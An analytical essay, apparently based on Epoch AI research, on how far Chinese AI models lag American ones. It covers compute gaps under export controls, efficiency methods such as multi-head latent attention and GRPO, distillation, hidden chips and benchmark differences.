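Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans keep describing China as catching up, although evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind. The size of the lag has changed much less than news coverage of it.

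### Chinese models and open-weight models

The gap between Chinese and American models differs from the gap between open-weight and closed models. People often treat them as one because almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best American ones are closed. But Alibaba and ByteDance keep their best models closed, and Meta, OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral have released open-weight models. In August 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B brought open models within seven Arena points of the best closed model.

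The open-weight lag and the Chinese lag can also move separately. If Moonshot and DeepSeek stopped publishing their models' parameters, the open-weight lag would grow while the Chinese lag stayed the same. Companies do change their release policies. Baidu switched to open releases after DeepSeek's success, and Meta has moved towards closed ones.

Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimate in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months. The best open models in early 2026 were Chinese, so the Chinese lag could not have been longer than the open-weight lag if both were measured the same way.

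The four-month figure is hard to reconcile with the difference in scores. Epoch AI gives the average gap as 8 points, and the frontier usually takes almost seven months to advance that far, at 14 points a year. Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest open models of that period, was five months behind at release by the method used for Chinese models. A four-month lag by one measure may therefore be roughly equivalent to a lag of six or seven months by another.

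### Why a tenfold gap does not cost years

By the delay formula, a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute is 20 months behind in compute if everyone's compute grows fourfold a year. If its methods are as good as theirs and improve threefold a year, it is only 11 months behind in effective compute. Under the same assumptions, a 16-fold gap puts it 13 months behind in effective compute. Heffernan reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also estimated that a 16-fold advantage in training compute would produce a 13-month lead if Chinese companies did not learn from American models' outputs.

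The actual lag is about half as long. At twelvefold annual growth, a seven-month lag means 4.3 times less effective compute. A developer with ten times less compute must therefore get about 2.3 times as much out of each chip as its rivals. A 16-fold gap with a lag of six and a half months requires about a fourfold advantage.

This calculation depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, a tenfold compute gap amounts to a lag of only seven and a half months, and Chinese developers need no advantage in efficiency, though they would still have to keep up with fast-improving methods.

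The lag also stays constant only if American and Chinese compute grow at the same rate. If American compute grew fourfold a year and Chinese compute threefold, the lag in effective compute would grow by about 1.4 months every year.

In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with few chips could gain efficiency: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps developers with few chips more than those with many. For example, a method that doubles everyone's efficiency does not change a tenfold gap.

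### Invention: multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention in May 2024. Like grouped-query attention, it reduces the memory a model needs for the keys and values of earlier tokens, but it does so by compressing them rather than sharing them among heads.

For each token, the layer computes a short list of numbers, c, and stores only that. It can recover the key for any head by multiplying c by a matrix U that the model learned in training. In practice it doesn't have to. The score for a query q and a key Uc is

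q · (Uc) = (Uᵀq) · c

The model can therefore transform the new token's query once and compare the result directly with the stored lists of all earlier tokens. The same shortcut works for the values. The method for marking token positions interferes with it, so the layer stores a few extra numbers for position.

In DeepSeek-V3, c has 512 numbers and the position part has 64. The model has 61 layers, with 128 heads each and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, the alternatives compare as follows:

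| Method | Numbers stored per token and layer | Memory for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 32,768 | 524 GB |
| Grouped-query attention with 8 groups | 2,048 | 33 GB |
| Multi-head latent attention | 576 | 9 GB |

A method that DeepSeek published in May 2024 lets a chip hold many more conversations at once, which leaves more chips for research. Moonshot used it in Kimi K2 14 months later, in July 2025.

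Epoch AI doubts that the pressure to innovate under export controls outweighs the leading companies' advantages. It agrees that scarcity pushes developers towards risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, while companies with very large training runs have more to lose from a failure. But the leaders can run more experiments, and methods like the Transformer help most at the largest scale. The leaders also pay junior researchers more, around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The modern language model, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

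DeepSeek also published its method, multi-head latent attention, so American companies can use it. Nobody outside those companies knows whether they do. If they do, the method has helped both sides and left the gap between them about the same.

### Copying: reasoning models

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. The company did not publish the training method, but several other developers had reasoning models within six months.

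| Model | Developer | Release | Months since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | November 2024 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | 6 |

The central technique is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. For programming tasks, the program runs the model's code to test whether it works. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely and the others less likely. The model learns which ways of working lead to correct answers, so nobody has to show it how to reason.

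DeepSeek's version is called GRPO. Older methods trained a second network to predict how well the model would do on each problem, so that they could tell a good attempt from an easy problem. According to Stanford HAI, GRPO drops this network and compares a group of attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success counts as (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = +1.7 and each failure as −0.6. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

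DeepSeek published its reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI's o1, so it already had an important part of the method. OpenAI mainly showed DeepSeek how far reinforcement learning could go.

Knowing that a rival has made an approach work is valuable because it tells researchers when to persist. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 10% chance that an approach can work and that, if it can, each attempt has a 30% chance of success. The laboratory's chance of success within four attempts is 7.6%. After four failures, it should believe there is less than a 3% chance that the approach can work, and it would probably give up. Once a rival has shown that the approach works, the chance of success within four attempts is 76%, and a failure only means that the details were wrong.

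Biology provides another example. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew only the outline of its design. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, using about half as much compute. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on one test, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2.

Release dates can understate or overstate how long a laboratory took to copy a rival's work. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so DeepSeek's true lag may have been longer than four months. But Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of the announcement, five months before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

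Even a developer that knew exactly what to do might need three months to train a new model, and its rivals would keep improving in the meantime. American companies also copy methods from others by reading Chinese papers and hiring researchers from elsewhere. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying methods makes up for much of a tenfold gap.

### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Distillation helps developers with few chips more than those with many. Strictly, it means training a model to match the probabilities a stronger model assigns to every possible next token. Developers without access to those probabilities can train on the stronger model's text instead, and people now also call this distillation.

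DeepSeek tested distillation by having R1 write about 800,000 examples, roughly 4 billion tokens in all, and training Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on them. Epoch AI compares the results on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
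| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much of R1's ability the smaller models keep depends on the test. The 7-billion-parameter model keeps 95% of R1's score on MATH but only about 70% on AIME and GPQA. The smallest model does little better on GPQA than the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The 32-billion-parameter model does nearly as much arithmetic per token as R1 but needs about a twentieth of the memory, because R1 has 671 billion parameters in total.

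Epoch AI estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed severalfold on a broad range of tasks and by far more on a few narrow ones, but this is a weak guess based on patchy evidence. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its recipe. A severalfold saving would provide most or all of the twofold to fourfold advantage that the length of the lag seems to require. The Institute for Progress, as Heffernan reports, similarly estimates that distillation removes about half of the 13-month delay that the compute gap would otherwise cause.

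Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If these averaged 10,000 tokens each, they would total 100 billion tokens, 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used for its Qwen experiment.

A developer can't rely on distillation alone. Reasoning models still seem to need their own reinforcement learning, which requires chips and software. American companies can also restrict access to their best models, and Ahmed reports that they have begun to defend against distillation. If the Institute for Progress is right, a complete block could eventually double the Chinese lag.

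DeepSeek's models improved in 2025 through better methods and data, without more compute. According to Epoch AI, its best score rose from 139.3 for R1 in January to 144.7 for V3.2-Exp in September, while the estimated compute used to train each model stayed at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek took a little over eight months to make a gain that takes about four and a half months at the frontier. The compute estimates leave out experiments, and the scores don't show how much of the gain came from DeepSeek's own ideas and how much from other companies' models.

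### Hidden chips and flattering tests

Smuggled and rented chips make the shortage look more severe than it is. If a Chinese developer has a fifth of its rivals' compute rather than a tenth, the delay formula gives a lag of about eight months. That is close to the actual lag, so there would be little need to assume that the developer is unusually efficient. American critics accused Moonshot of training partly on restricted chips in Thailand, according to Heffernan, and the Chinese embassy called the accusations unfounded. Rental costs should appear in a company's accounts, so rented chips affect estimates of national computing power more than comparisons of company spending.

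Benchmarks can make Chinese laboratories' lag behind American ones look shorter than it is. Models trained for particular tests do better on them than on similar work, and distillation may widen this gap. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it was about as good as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

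The difference is largest on private tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics contests, within four points of GPT-5.5 on each. On PortBench, a private test in which models translate programs into another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the result, but CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the scores.

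If Chinese developers have more hidden chips than estimated, they get less out of each chip than it seems. A lag longer than estimated would also mean they are less efficient, but only slightly. With a lag of eight months instead of seven, the efficiency advantage needed to offset a tenfold gap falls from about 2.3-fold to 1.9-fold.

### If every laboratory were short of chips

A worldwide chip shortage would probably delay AI more than the Chinese case suggests. Chinese developers learned from o1 that reinforcement learning works at scale, and they could train on the outputs of far more expensive models. If every laboratory had a tenth of the chips, nobody would have built those models yet.

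| Effect of having a tenth of the compute | Delay |
|---|---|
| Only some developers are short, and they can learn from the rest (China) | about 7 months |
| Every developer is short, but methods improve on schedule | 11 months |
| Every developer is short, and methods fall behind as much as compute does | 20 months |

The last two rows come from the delay formula and assume that compute falls once and then grows fourfold a year again.

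The longest delay in the table is more plausible in a worldwide shortage than in the Chinese case. American companies have kept running large experiments throughout the controls, and their results reach China through papers, rumours and the models themselves. Because most of the world's experiments continued, the Chinese case can't show how much a shortage slows the discovery of new methods, so it gives only limited support to Barnett's view that controls barely slow algorithm research.

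Some of what Chinese developers achieved would still be possible without a leader. DeepSeek did not need a stronger model to invent multi-head latent attention. If all laboratories were short of chips, they could copy such inventions from each other and would have more reason to look for new ones than they do now.

The rules of November 2026 may provide a better test. If they cut off rented chips while American companies restrict distillation, Chinese developers will lose both compute and some of their access to the leaders' work. If their lag then grew from six months towards a year in 2027 or 2028, that would suggest this access had been compensating for the chip shortage. However, it would be hard to separate the effect of losing compute from the effect of losing access, and American companies may also pull ahead by using their larger supply of chips to run AI systems that speed up their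 research.
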